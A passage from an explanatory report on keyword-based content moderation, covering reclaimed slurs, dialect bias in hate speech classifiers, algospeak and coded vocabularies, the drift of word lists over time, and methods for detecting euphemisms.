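Deleting the word from the list wouldn't solve the problem, since other people still use it as an insult. Some people the Oversight Board consulted pointed out that part of the audience may hear a reclaimed word as a slur whatever the speaker intends. Keeping the word on the list and making exceptions is a reasonable compromise, but it depends on moderators seeing enough context. In a later case from Argentina, someone spread a political poem over several images, and moderators assessed only the image with slurs in it. The Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* recommends letting moderators see the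 whole post before they decide.

Meta was still making this kind of mistake in 2026. Meta's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships* (2026) concerns a Brazilian post celebrating older lesbian couples, which the company removed because two of its images contained a slur. The user who posted it told the Oversight Board that lesbians like her use the word to give it a new meaning. In June the Board decided five more cases together, including one about a podcast clip in which a Greek drag queen uses a slur to describe themselves, according to Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026). OutFront Magazine quotes the Board's criticism of Meta's "repeated errors" in applying the exception. The Board chooses which cases to hear, so we can't use these to estimate how often Meta gets reclaimed words wrong.

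### Dialect

In the case of the Arabic words, the Oversight Board said that judging Meta's enforcement as a whole was not enough, and that the company also had to consider the effects on particular marginalised groups. Research on African American English shows how much an overall figure can hide. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained learned classifiers on two widely used collections of tweets that people had labelled for offensiveness. They then compared the mistakes on tweets in African American English with those on tweets in what they call White-aligned English. A statistical model assigned each tweet to a dialect by its words. These are the results for the collection of about 25,000 tweets:

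| | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Non-offensive tweets classified as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Offensive or hateful tweets classified as neither | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier was more accurate on African American English, yet it was five times as likely to call a non-offensive tweet offensive if it was in that dialect. Its accuracy could still be high because few of the African American English tweets carried a non-offensive label. The classifier made mistakes on only 5.7% of tweets in the dialect, so at most about one in eight can have had that label. On the other collection, of about 100,000 tweets, the classifier labelled 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English.

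Some of the difference came from the people who labelled the tweets. In a separate experiment, Sap and colleagues asked online workers whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone. Without further information, 42.5% of the answers were yes. This fell to 33.1% when the instructions named the dialect, and to 30.1% when they asked workers to consider the author's likely race. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have answered more cautiously once the instructions mentioned race. But the tweets' wording didn't change, so the labels depended partly on what the workers knew about the author.

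*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on five sets of Twitter data. For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (2021), Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes ran tweets by prominent American drag queens through Perspective, Google's tool for scoring toxicity. The tool rated a significant number of the accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults as a form of affection, and a tool that scores each tweet alone can easily mistake these for abuse.

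All three studies tested learned classifiers, so their percentages aren't error rates for word lists. A list isn't trained on labelled examples, so it can't pick up the labellers' prejudices from them. Its effect on a dialect depends on which words its author chose, and a short list of rare slurs might barely affect African American English. But a list can't be retrained to take the surrounding words into account, as a classifier could. Sap and colleagues give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in African American English as "I saw him yesterday". Perspective scored the first at 95% for toxicity and the second at 6%. A list containing "ass" would likewise flag the first sentence and not the second.

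The researchers who assembled the smaller collection of tweets also started with a word list, using 1,000 terms from an online database of hate speech. This may be why so few of the collection's African American English tweets were non-offensive. Replacing a word list with a learned classifier therefore may not remove the list's bias, because a list may have been used to select the training data.

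### What people stop writing

If people expect a filter to block a word, some use coded spellings and others avoid the subject. Those who avoid it file no appeals and are missing from the platform's false-positive rate, which counts only texts that somebody wrote.

Journalists had good reason to be cautious about "shaheed". The Oversight Board worried that news organisations might avoid reporting on people on Meta's list, since they could lose their page after a few removals. Meta keeps the list secret, so they couldn't check in advance who was on it. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, complains that Meta also refuses to disclose which terms it bans completely. Where a listed group holds power, people who criticise it may need to use a respectful form of address for their own safety, and the rule could punish them for using it.

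Many people told BSR that users' posts had reached fewer people during the crisis of May 2021, and many of those affected saw Meta as another powerful entity repressing their voice. Some of them were probably right, given what happened to #AlAqsa and the penalties users received for posts Meta had wrongly removed. But their suspicion doesn't prove suppression, and BSR identified other possible causes for the lower reach. Meta had deliberately reduced the visibility of all repeatedly reshared posts in the region, regardless of content, and two technical faults had affected Instagram stories worldwide on 5 and 6 May.

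Users could not reliably tell these causes apart, because Meta did not notify them when it reduced a post's visibility. Someone who stopped posting about Al-Aqsa after a drop in views might have been reacting to a software fault. The lost speech is a harm of moderation whatever caused the drop, but the person may be wrong about the cause, and a platform could reduce the harm by telling users what it had done.

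The end of the "shaheed" ban gives a rough idea of how much speech had been missing. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the Oversight Board found 19.5% more a day containing the word in October 2024 to April 2025 than in March to August 2024. It collected 31,498 posts, or roughly 72 a day before the change and 86 after, if all of them fall within those two periods.

The increase includes both posts that Meta would once have removed and posts that people would once have been afraid to write. It may also reflect Israeli soldiers' killing of Yahya Sinwar, the leader of Hamas, in October 2024, which would have led more people to use the word under any policy. Meta could help separate these explanations by publishing how many posts it used to remove for using the word, but in its request to the Board it said only that they made up "a significant percentage" of violations in Arabic-speaking regions.

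## Coded vocabularies that users build around banned words

People who expect a filter to block a word can often discuss the same subject by changing the word. TikTok users write "seggs" for "sex" and "unalive" for "kill", and some put a dollar sign in "lesbian". Algospeak is wording that people change to avoid automated moderation while still being understood by readers. The name dates from about 2021, but Instagram users were already respelling banned hashtags in 2012.

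People often disguise harmless posts because they distrust the filter, as the Plymouth user did by writing "Oe" for "Hoe". Once a coded word catches on, many people use it without thinking about filters.

### Who is meant to understand

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) borrows a distinction from linguistics between addressees, whom a speaker is talking to, and bystanders, who might overhear. A writer of algospeak wants the addressees to understand and an automated bystander to miss the meaning. Someone who encrypts a message wants nearly the reverse, since they don't mind machines processing it as long as people without the key can't read it.

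Asking who should and shouldn't understand also separates algospeak from other indirect language:

| | Meant to understand | Meant not to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Slang | The speaker's group, and often anyone else | Usually nobody in particular |
| Euphemism | Everyone | Nobody |
| Dog whistle | Sympathisers | Other people, who might object |
| Cipher | Whoever has the key | Everyone else |
| Algospeak | Human readers, including strangers | Automated moderation |

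Dog whistles are the easiest to confuse with algospeak. *Stronger Together* (2025), a paper on hate speech research, describes them as coded political language that wins support from one group without provoking another. A dog whistle may also get past a filter, but its author is mainly hiding its meaning from other people. A TikTok creator who writes "seggs" usually wants as many people as possible to understand it, so the spelling can't stray too far from "sex".

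In 2022 some TikTok creators added the words "fake body" to videos of people in light clothing, hoping that the moderation system would classify the videos as containing no real nudity. This practice fits the definition badly because the words were meant to be taken literally by the system and hid no meaning from it. Human viewers had no use for them.

The definition also depends on the writer's purpose, which neither a filter nor a reader can observe. The same word can therefore be algospeak in one post and not in another.

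### "Unalive"

Grammarphobia's *To unalive, or not to unalive* (2024) traces the verb "unalive" to a joke in a 2013 episode of the cartoon *Ultimate Spider-Man*, in which Deadpool announces a plan to "unalive" his enemies and explains that he can't say "the k-word" out loud. The verb appeared on TikTok in early 2021. By the end of that year it was so common on social media that the American Dialect Society chose it as Euphemism of the Year, defining it as a substitute that people use to avoid filters.

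By 2024 people were using "unalive" where there was no filter to avoid. The linguist Adam Aleksic had heard from teachers whose pupils wrote essays about Hamlet "unaliving himself". A Seattle museum wrote on a placard that the musician Kurt Cobain had "un-alived himself". Aleksic thinks young people now use the word because it makes death easier to talk about.

A coded word can also be a euphemism, and people use euphemisms even when there is no filter. Some of the people interviewed for *Words Left Unspoken*, a study of those who support someone after a suicide attempt, avoided the word "suicide" completely.

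The definition still works for "unalive" if we apply it to particular uses of the word. The cartoon joke and the placard are not algospeak, while a TikTok post from 2021 probably is. This makes algospeak hard to detect automatically, because the string is the same every time. A platform that added "unalive" to its list to catch people evading the ban on "kill" would also catch the pupil quoting from an essay on Hamlet. The Independent's *From 'unalive' to 'Let's go Brandon'* describes children who are still learning English and have picked up this vocabulary along with the rest. Some of them may know "unalive" without ever having heard "suicide", so they aren't using one word to avoid the other.

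*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* included the word in its list of terms for finding signs of suicide risk in what adolescents typed on their phones. For that purpose, it hardly matters whether the writer was trying to avoid a filter or simply talks that way.

### After Instagram banned the tags

In April 2012 Instagram restricted some hashtags used to promote eating disorders. It blocked searches for certain tags and showed a warning before the results for others. In *Thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied what happened next, using about 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. They identified 17 moderated tags, searched for similar strings, and checked the results by hand. They found 672 lexical variants, which are altered spellings that readers still recognise, an average of about 40 per moderated tag.

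Communities that used the variants showed 15% to 30% more participation and support for the content. The tags used alongside them also contained more expressions of self-harm, toxicity and vulnerability. The ban seems to have failed to break up these communities and may even have made them worse.

But the study had no control group, so it could not show how spelling would have changed without a ban. In *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia*, Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) compared Instagram with Twitter, which had not restricted the tags. They found variants in 51.9% of the Instagram posts and 15.0% of a sample of 4,043 tweets. After April 2012, the share of posts with a variant rose by 13.1 percentage points on Instagram but did not change significantly on Twitter. This is good evidence that the ban led people to change their spelling.

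It probably accounts for only part of the variation, though. If variants rose by 13 points to reach roughly half of all posts, they must already have been common on Instagram before any ban. The Instagram figure may also be inflated, because the researchers couldn't search for banned tags directly. They had to find posts through other tags and may have missed people who used only the original spelling.

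Many of the variants may not be evasion. The 672 include plurals and foreign-language words, which people would use with or without a ban. Stewart and colleagues sort the variants by edit distance, the number of single-character changes between a variant and the original tag. Variants one change away appear in 41.1% of the posts, far more than any other group. The three most common are "anarexia", "bulimic" and "eatingdisorders". The first is a misspelling, but the other two are ordinary English, and a person who tags a post "eatingdisorders" may not know about a ban on the singular.

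Stewart and colleagues compared engagement on posts by the same person, which removes the effect of some people being more popular than others. In this comparison, using a variant made no significant difference to the number of comments. Likes rose slightly with the number of altered characters, but by an estimated few per cent at most for a typical variant. The 15% to 30% higher engagement reported by Chancellor and colleagues therefore probably has more to do with who used the variants than with the variants themselves.

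Members tended to use variant spellings when they were new and return to standard ones later, while newcomers kept the overall number rising. If people had altered their spelling only to evade the ban, we would expect them to keep doing so as long as it lasted. Stewart and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the pattern. Newcomers may have wanted to prove that they belonged, or to claim an unusual tag as their own. The third explanation, and the only one that involves evasion, is that some of them were former members who had come back more cautious after Instagram closed their accounts.

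The finding about self-harm is harder to interpret. The ban may have pushed people towards more extreme material by isolating them with others who shared it. But the people most committed to such material had the strongest reason to use a new spelling, and they would have posted the same material under any tag. Stewart and colleagues found that long-term members were slightly more likely to use variants, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

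### Leaving out the tags

Hashtags help both strangers and moderators find a post, so some people stopped using them. For *Beyond the hashtag*, Gerrard (2018) opened new accounts on Instagram and Tumblr, a blogging site, and looked for posts promoting eating disorders by means other than hashtag searches. She searched for words in account names and profiles on Instagram, and on Tumblr she followed topics and looked at the blogs the site recommended.

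Only 779 (30%) of the 2,612 posts Gerrard examined had hashtags. People recognised one another by other signs, such as personal details in a profile or the style of a photograph. Many also wrote in their profiles that they were "not pro-anything", which she interprets partly as a message to moderators.

Gerrard concludes that users were avoiding tags because platforms policed them. Some surely were, but her figures can't show how many, because she had no count from before the restrictions. Her explanation also implies that tags would be rarer on the stricter site, but they were more common there. Instagram blocked searches for some tags, and 35% of the posts there had hashtags. Tumblr only showed a message offering support, and 22% of its posts had them. The two sites have different customs, so this doesn't refute her, but it suggests that people had other reasons for leaving tags out. They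 may not have needed them, since the sites recommended more such posts to Gerrard, sometimes by email.

Word matching could still find the Instagram users. They left terms such as "thinspiration", which promotes extreme thinness, out of the place Instagram was checking, but Gerrard found the users because their names or profiles contained those terms.

Her work does reveal a problem with the larger studies, which collected posts by hashtag and so missed anyone who had stopped using hashtags. We can't tell from the 2.5 million posts whether the ban reduced the total amount of such material or moved some of it to posts the studies didn't collect.

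The same communities now also rely on pictures and sounds. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) reports that current videos combine respelled words with images whose meaning only insiders recognise. A word list cannot match these images, even if it includes every respelling.

### What creators believe is banned

People in China invented euphemisms to evade keyword censorship decades ago, and they now use coded words well beyond politics. Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured how common such words are in videos that retell film plots. The video creators caption their narration and sometimes replace a Chinese character in the captions with Latin letters. Zhao gives the example of "elf", which few people would expect to be on a blocklist.

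The study covers 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of these channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually have many more followers. Zhao built a dictionary of 2,067 altered words by having a language model suggest them and checking its suggestions by hand. The dictionary includes only words in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters, so it leaves out emojis and nicknames such as "Uncle Hat" for the police.

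About 80% of the channels altered words, but only 15% of the videos contained an altered word. Even in the most affected subjects, creators usually wrote the word normally:

| Subject | Altered uses | Share of all uses |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |

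"Most" and "first" are on the list because Chinese law forbids advertisers to make absolute claims, such as calling a product the best. A narrator who says that a character arrived first isn't advertising, but creators still altered such words more than 10,000 times.

To infer why creators altered these words, Zhao used Cizhua and Check51, two commercial tools that creators use to check text before posting it. He restored the original words in the captions and ran a random 5% of the text through both tools. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered, and at least one tool flagged 61 of them. The tools also gave thousands of warnings about words that creators had left alone. Creators and the companies behind the tools evidently had quite different ideas about which words were dangerous.

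From this, Zhao argues that creators respond to what they believe is banned, whether or not it is. Douyin's vice president, Liang Li, has disputed such beliefs. He has said that the wording rules Douyin publishes for people who sell goods there do not apply to ordinary users. Users commonly write "mi", the word for rice, in place of "money", but Li dismissed the need for this as a rumour and blamed unofficial guides that list supposedly sensitive words. Douyin also claims that it can moderate sensitive words even when people alter them. If both statements are true, many of these substitutions replace words that ordinary users are allowed to write, and the rest do not prevent moderation.

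Neither the tools nor Li can settle what Douyin restricts. The tools' makers are guessing and have a commercial reason to warn too often, while Douyin has a reason to play down its restrictions. Zhao did not observe Douyin's moderation decisions, so creators may be worrying needlessly about the 110 unflagged words, or the tools may have missed real restrictions. His argument about belief is still persuasive, because creators can't see how Douyin makes its decisions either and have to act on what they have heard.

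Zhao compared 498 videos in which creators had inserted their own advertisement with other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. Creators altered words such as "most" in 3.0% of cases in the videos with advertisements and 2.2% in the others, which makes sense because the advertising law might apply to the former. But they altered words about the police in only 1.3% of cases in the videos with advertisements, compared with 3.3% in the others. Creators who feared losing a video over the word "police" should have been more careful when a sponsor was paying. Zhao can't explain the drop. With so few videos, it may be partly chance, but it could also mean that some creators alter words out of habit or because other creators do.

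The dictionary also contains hardly any variants of politicians' names or of words about gay and transgender people. Zhao suspects that creators consider these subjects too risky to mention in any spelling. If so, a coded vocabulary covers the subjects people think are risky but still possible to discuss, and leaves out the ones they have abandoned.

All this happens partly because platforms such as Discord and Meta keep their lists secret, so users have to guess what is on them. As these guesses spread, people avoid or disguise words that no filter would have blocked.

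### Harmless and harmful users

In June and July 2022, 19 TikTok creators explained in interviews why they used algospeak. Most lived in the United States, and they posted about topics including sex education, books and pole dancing. Zhao cites these interviews as evidence that the main motive is to avoid moderation that creators see as inconsistent and biased. Many had learned what to avoid by trial and error, while others had studied TikTok's guidelines or copied fellow creators.

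The creators' most concrete complaint was that TikTok ignored context. One, who makes educational videos about sexual assault, had a video removed for harassment or bullying after writing out the word "harassment" in it. Similar videos stayed up when the creator partly masked the word. Another, who discusses race and LGBTQ issues, posted one video 11 times before TikTok showed it to many people. The rules allowed what these creators were trying to publish, so they would have had no reason to write in code if the filter had judged their meaning correctly.

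They couldn't always tell what had caused a removal, however, so they relied on their own theories of the filter, as users did on Douyin, and disagreed about which words were risky. During the debate over abortion rights that summer, one creator who discussed it openly was surprised that others thought they needed code words.

The interviews don't show how many users of algospeak are harmless. The researchers found participants by searching TikTok for 70 coded terms, and they excluded videos that displayed graphic nudity, violence, crime or extremism. Of the 198 creators they contacted, 19 took part. People who use coded words to spread hatred were unlikely to be among those contacted, and even less likely to volunteer.

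Some users build coded vocabularies around banned words. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) examined 1,755 potentially harmful videos that Douyin and Kwai, another Chinese video app, had recommended to teenagers. At least 11% used coded terms in their titles, captions or speech, so that the subject sounded innocent to anyone who didn't know the code. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025) describes far-right TikTok users who evade moderation with sounds as well as altered words. But it also found that very few of the hateful videos disappeared, even when the hatred was explicit, so they might have survived without any code. The study suggests that this may be because TikTok relies on reports from users.

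The two Chinese studies give no evidence that harmful users disguise their words much more often than harmless ones, so they give no reason to treat an altered word as a warning sign. Coded terms appeared in at least 11% of the harmful videos for teenagers, while Zhao found altered words in 15% of ordinary film summaries. These figures shouldn't be compared directly, because the studies counted different kinds of code, both undercounted it, and films contain a lot of killing. But they show that disguised words are common in videos that nobody has much reason to remove.

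Harmless and harmful users also use the same coded words. Aleksic told The 21st Show, a radio programme, that people on TikTok came to use "unalive" seriously, to discuss their mental health and share resources. Someone encouraging another person to die can use the same verb. Sex educators use a corn emoji to mean "porn", and someone advertising porn can do the same. People who condemn Nazis and people who admire them can both write "not see". In the communities that Gerrard studied, posts promoting eating disorders often appeared alongside posts about recovery, so even knowing which community a coded word came from would not reveal what the writer meant.

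It is hard to prevent harmless and malicious users from sharing coded words, because a coded word is useful only if readers recognise it. When thousands of harmless creators make a word familiar, they also make it useful to people with worse intentions. If the platform then bans that word too, its filter will again block educators, who adopted it after losing posts over the original.

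## How word lists go out of date, and what limits evasion

A fixed word list becomes less accurate because of drift, a change over time in the words people use. People add to drift when they replace a banned word with a coded one, but it also happens without evasion, because events bring new words and old words pick up new meanings.

### Why the list keeps growing

When a platform lists a word, some users respell or replace it. The platform then adds the new versions or loosens its matching rule. The broader filter flags more harmless posts, which gives the people who wrote them a reason to alter their spelling too. The platform then has more versions to add.

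Creators who keep their own word lists update them themselves. In *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025), a study of moderation tools against hatred of disabled people, one creator describes "constantly updating" her word filters with new variations. Other participants complained that their filters hid harmless comments and still let hateful ones through.

Sood, Antin and Churchill (2012), in *Using Crowdsourcing to Improve Profanity Detection*, measured the drawbacks of a longer list. They paid online workers to label comments from a social news site, and 9.4% of the 6,354 comments they used contained profanity. They then tried two lists, one that forum owners shared and one that volunteers had written for a website. The counts below are calculated from their rounded percentages, so they are approximate.

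| List | Precision | Recall | Profane comments caught | Harmless comments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum owners' list | 64% | 20% | 119 | 67 |
| Volunteers' list | 56% | 37% | 221 | 174 |
| Both together | 52% | 39% | 233 | 215 |

Adding the other list to the volunteers' list would catch about a dozen more profane comments and flag about 40 more harmless ones. Only about a quarter of the comments that the extra entries flagged were profane, compared with more than half for the combined list. This drop is probably typical, since people list the obvious words first and are left with the rare and ambiguous ones.

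Software can suggest new entries. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) used a program to find words that appear in the same contexts as words already on a list of 749. The researchers had to clean the list first, because one source listed "India" as a slur, which would have led the program to suggest other countries. They still rejected 36% of its suggestions by hand. The largest of the resulting lists had 1,433 words.

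The longer list did help. When a learned classifier used it as one input, recall on hateful tweets rose from 74% to 93% and precision from 74% to 86%. So new entries need not lower precision if a classifier weighs them against other information before the system acts. But the finished system flagged a post that read "typical sigma behavior", which Ali and colleagues count as a success. A plain keyword filter with "sigma" on its list would also flag statistics students who use the word in its technical sense.

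"Sigma" is an old word that has gained a new use without being respelled. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, looked for words that have become insults while keeping their innocent meaning, such as "snowflake" and "ratchet". They began with 21,263 entries from nine existing lists and ended with 19 words, which have 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones in total. They selected words that had both kinds of sense, so the figures don't show how common such words are, but a list that blocks any of the 19 will also block innocent uses, as with "hoe".

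### The spellings of one word

A listed word can have thousands of altered spellings, though these seem an easier problem because the writer still means that word. Suppose the pear growers also ban posts about cherries, and readers will accept three forms of each of the eight letters in "cherries": the letter itself and two other characters that resemble it. The word then has 3⁸ = 6,561 spellings, and a filter that looks only for "cherries" misses 6,560 of them. At Discord's limit of 1,000 terms in a rule, an administrator would need seven rules to list them all.

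The administrator could use approximate matching instead and choose how many changed characters to allow. The number of spellings with exactly *k* altered letters is C(8, *k*) × 2ᵏ, where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* letters out of eight. Adding these up gives the coverage at each setting:

| Changes allowed | Spellings covered | Share of 6,561 | Ordinary words that also match |
|---|---|---|---|
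| 1 | 17 | 0.3% | sherries |
| 2 | 129 | 2% | berries, carries, theories |
| 3 | 577 | 9% | worries, series, queries |
| 4 | 1,697 | 26% | stories, cookies, tries |
| 8 | 6,561 | 100% | every word of up to eight letters |

The filter already flags the word "theories" when it covers only 2% of the spellings, and to cover them all it would have to flag nearly everything anyone writes.

A pattern does much better because it can accept only the three forms at each position, so one rule covers all 6,561 spellings and none of the ordinary words in the table. Wang and colleagues built a similar option into the rule-writing tool they tested, because earlier research had found that people struggle to think of every variant. If users adopt a fourth form for one letter, though, the pattern misses it.

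Approximate matching also works better if it skips real words. In a trial run, Sood and colleagues found that their matcher flagged "shirt" and "Mike", so they exempted every word in an English dictionary and every common first name. With this change, approximate matching raised the recall of the volunteers' list from 37% to 42% and lowered precision by only one point, a better trade-off than adding the second list. The exemption also covers any coded word that is already in the dictionary, but respelling rules can't help with those words anyway.

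### Evasion within one conversation

Roblox users can respond to the filter within seconds. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* covers 2,040,839 lines of public chat from 105,214 users, recorded in four popular games during 2024 and 2025. Roblox had partly masked 88,273 of these lines, or 4.3%. The researchers saw only hash signs in place of the masked words and could not check whether Roblox was right to hide them, so this figure is neither a base rate nor a false-positive rate.

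The researchers then read 12,612 messages by 94 users whose messages Roblox had masked before. Some users reworded or respelled what the filter had hidden, and some used a substitute. Others split a message across several lines, or tried one version after another to learn what would get through. A longer word list can't catch a split message, because no single line contains the word. The researchers therefore recommend judging conversations as a whole, which takes far more computing power than checking each line.

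The researchers chose the 94 users from those with at least seven masked messages each. They were looking for kinds of evasion and stopped when further users revealed no new ones, so the study doesn't show how common evasion is among the other 105,000 users. It also doesn't show how many people stopped discussing a subject after seeing the hash signs once. Many players are children, whose messages often contain accidental misspellings, and a child who retypes a masked message may only want to be understood.

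This is also not a test of a word list. How Roblox's filter works is not public, but the company's documentation describes it as using AI. The filter sometimes masked whole phrases, which fits that description. Still, hash signs from a word list would invite the same responses.

A small group of users accounted for most of the masked messages. The study suggests sending these users' conversations to a slower, more capable model, which would let Roblox respond to persistent evasion without broadening the filter for everyone else.

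### How fast accuracy falls

Where nobody is reacting to a filter, drift is slower, and researchers can measure it by training a classifier on older texts and testing it on newer ones. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, had 256,173 comments from a German newspaper's website, dated November 2018 to June 2020, along with the moderators' decision on each. They trained one classifier only on comments from before the test period. They trained another on the same number of comments from the whole 20 months. These are their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall in one number with a maximum of 1:

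| Test month | Trained on older comments | Trained on the whole period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.038 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.043 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.117 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.099 |

The first classifier lost 0.182 in seven months, but we can't attribute all of that to its age. The second lost 0.121 over the same months, so the comments were probably getting harder to classify in general. The difference between the two grew by only 0.061. That may understate the effect of age, because the second classifier was also partly out of date, with only a third of its training comments coming from the test period.

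The difference nearly tripled in March 2020, when the pandemic reached Germany. The word "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments for March and April. The difference would presumably have grown less in a calmer year. But Justen and colleagues cite a study of Italian tweets from before the pandemic in which the scores of two classifiers fell by 0.227 and 0.284 within six months.

In a second experiment, the researchers divided the comments into four-month blocks, trained a classifier on each block and tested it on the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test comments were newer than the training comments, but by little or nothing when the test comments were older. The researchers suggest that news coverage adds new vocabulary without dropping the old, since later stories build on earlier ones. If that also holds for word lists, missing entries cause most of the harm, and deleting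 obsolete ones won't help much.

Some of the evidence people cite for drift is weaker than it looks. Ali and colleagues report that classifiers that were 90% accurate on one collection of tweets were only 76% accurate on another, and conclude that language had changed. But the two collections, which Sap and colleagues also used in their study of dialect, date from about the same time, so differences in how people selected and labelled the tweets are a more likely explanation.

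*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 on the 2017 posts to 0.60 on the 2022 posts, and most of the other models declined too. Most of GPT-4o's decline came from a fall in the share of hateful posts in the data, because a lower base rate reduces precision and therefore F1. One small model apparently labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that about half of the posts were hateful in 2017 and only 29% in 2022. GPT-4o's scores imply that it detected about 80% of the hateful posts in both years, while its false-positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%.

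Their other experiment is better evidence that new words cause trouble. It used 341 pairs of sentences that were identical except that the second replaced one word with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling". Both sentences meant the same thing, so a model should have classified both as hateful or neither. Six of the 20 models changed their classification more than 10% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 9.4% of the time. Newer models may well do better.

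All these experiments tested learned classifiers or language models, so they do not measure how quickly a word list loses recall. A list should lose recall for the same reason, and unlike a classifier, it cannot use the rest of the sentence to recognise an unfamiliar insult.

### What altered wording costs the writer

If altering words were free, evasion would always win, since users can change a word faster than a platform can list it. But the more a writer alters, the fewer people understand. Fillies and colleagues turned this into a model. Let *d* be how heavily a text is altered. The share of readers who still understand it is roughly

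*U*(*d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(α(*d* − β)))

where β is the level at which half of them understand, and α is how steeply understanding falls around that level. The chance of detection, *D*(*d*), follows a similar curve with its own midpoint. A writer who wants to reach people without being caught is in effect trying to make *U*(*d*) × (1 − *D*(*d*)) as large as possible. Very light alteration fails because the filter catches it, and very heavy alteration fails because hardly anyone can read it.

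Majority Understandable Modulation is the threshold of alteration beyond which most readers can no longer follow most of the text. It depends on what the writer and readers already share, so a close community can tolerate heavier alteration than strangers can.

To test the model, the researchers wrote 20 sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and altered each in seven ways at five levels, from about 10% to about 50% of the words, which produced 700 texts. Seven language models then judged whether each text was misinformation, which measured detection, and tried to restore the original words, which measured comprehension.

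With all seven models, code words made text hard to understand before they made it hard to detect, which is a problem for anyone trying to reach strangers with a new code. With GPT-4o-mini, a single code word reduced correct restorations to 40%, and the fitted curve crosses the halfway mark at 0.85 code words. Detection fell to half only at 2.7 code words, or 3.7 according to the paper's appendix. For the other six models, comprehension fell to half at 0.5 to 1.2 code words and detection at 1.7 to 2.7.

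Altered spellings had much less effect on either. GPT-4o-mini still flagged more than 80% of the statements at the highest level of alteration, and its ability to restore the words never fell to half. No other model's detection fell to half before the fourth level. The other models' comprehension results were erratic, and the curve fit them poorly. The general pattern is still plausible, because a language model can usually read a spelling that people can easily read.

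The need to stay understandable doesn't protect word lists from evasion, because changing one letter is enough to get a word past an exact-match filter, and readers still understand it almost as well. That need limits evasion only if the filter can interpret text roughly as well as the audience.

The main weakness of the experiment is that language models stood in for human readers. The models also had to restore nearly the exact words, while a person who can't do that may still get the gist. And nobody had taught the models the codes. People learn a code word by meeting it repeatedly, as they did with "unalive", until it costs a reader no effort at all. The comprehension limit therefore slows a new code word down at the start, and weakens as the word becomes familiar. By then, moderators have had the same chance to learn it. (The limit might not hold at all if the intended reader is an AI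 model.)

In *Beyond Algorithmic Detection*, Agarwal and Falade (2026) studied 13,780 Reddit posts about climate that scored highly for evasive wording. They conclude that general readers can recognise a euphemistic label, but that it takes an expert to notice when someone misuses scientific jargon. A platform that relies on ordinary users to report coded language will therefore miss some of it.

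### Finding the new words

A platform can shorten the cycle by finding coded words before its moderators come across them. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, start from known terms, such as the formal names of drugs. Their program collects sentences that contain these names, hides the name in each, and has a language model predict the missing word. It discards a sentence if none of the known names is among the top five predictions, because the sentence could then be about anything. It then ranks the other words that the model predicts for the remaining sentences. In a sentence about "six overdoses in seven hours", for example, the hidden word is almost certainly a drug, so other words that would fit there may be slang for one.

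Of the program's top 20 candidates for drugs, 45% were on an official list of drug slang. This somewhat understates its success, because several of the apparent mistakes were real slang missing from the list. It worked about as well for weapons and sex but much worse for racial slurs, perhaps because people use slurs interchangeably with general swearwords. A second program tried to identify which of 33 drugs each slang term meant, and its first guess was right 20% of the time, compared with 3% for random guessing.

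That is good enough to give a moderator a list of words to look into, but not to update a filter automatically. Even a correctly identified drug term may be useless as a list entry. "Pot" is a common word for marijuana, for example, but cooks and gardeners use it too. Zhu and colleagues also had no data from people deliberately avoiding detection, since people on a drug forum write "pot" because it is the normal word there.

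*Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (Huertas-García, Huertas-Tato and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained to spot words disguised by altered spelling in five languages, which reached an F1 of 0.88 on synthetic examples. A platform could use such a model to restore the original word and then judge the post. It could instead penalise the disguise itself, but this would also catch the many harmless users who alter their spelling.

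### Banning the disguise

Chinese authorities and platforms have taken this second course. Chinese has many words that sound the same, and users have long written one in place of another. La Prensa Latina's *Chinese social networks crack down on tricks used to circumvent censorship* gives the example of "river crab", which sounds almost like "harmony", a euphemism for censorship. Advertisers of dubious loans and pornography also use such substitutions, so a platform can have non-political reasons to object to them.

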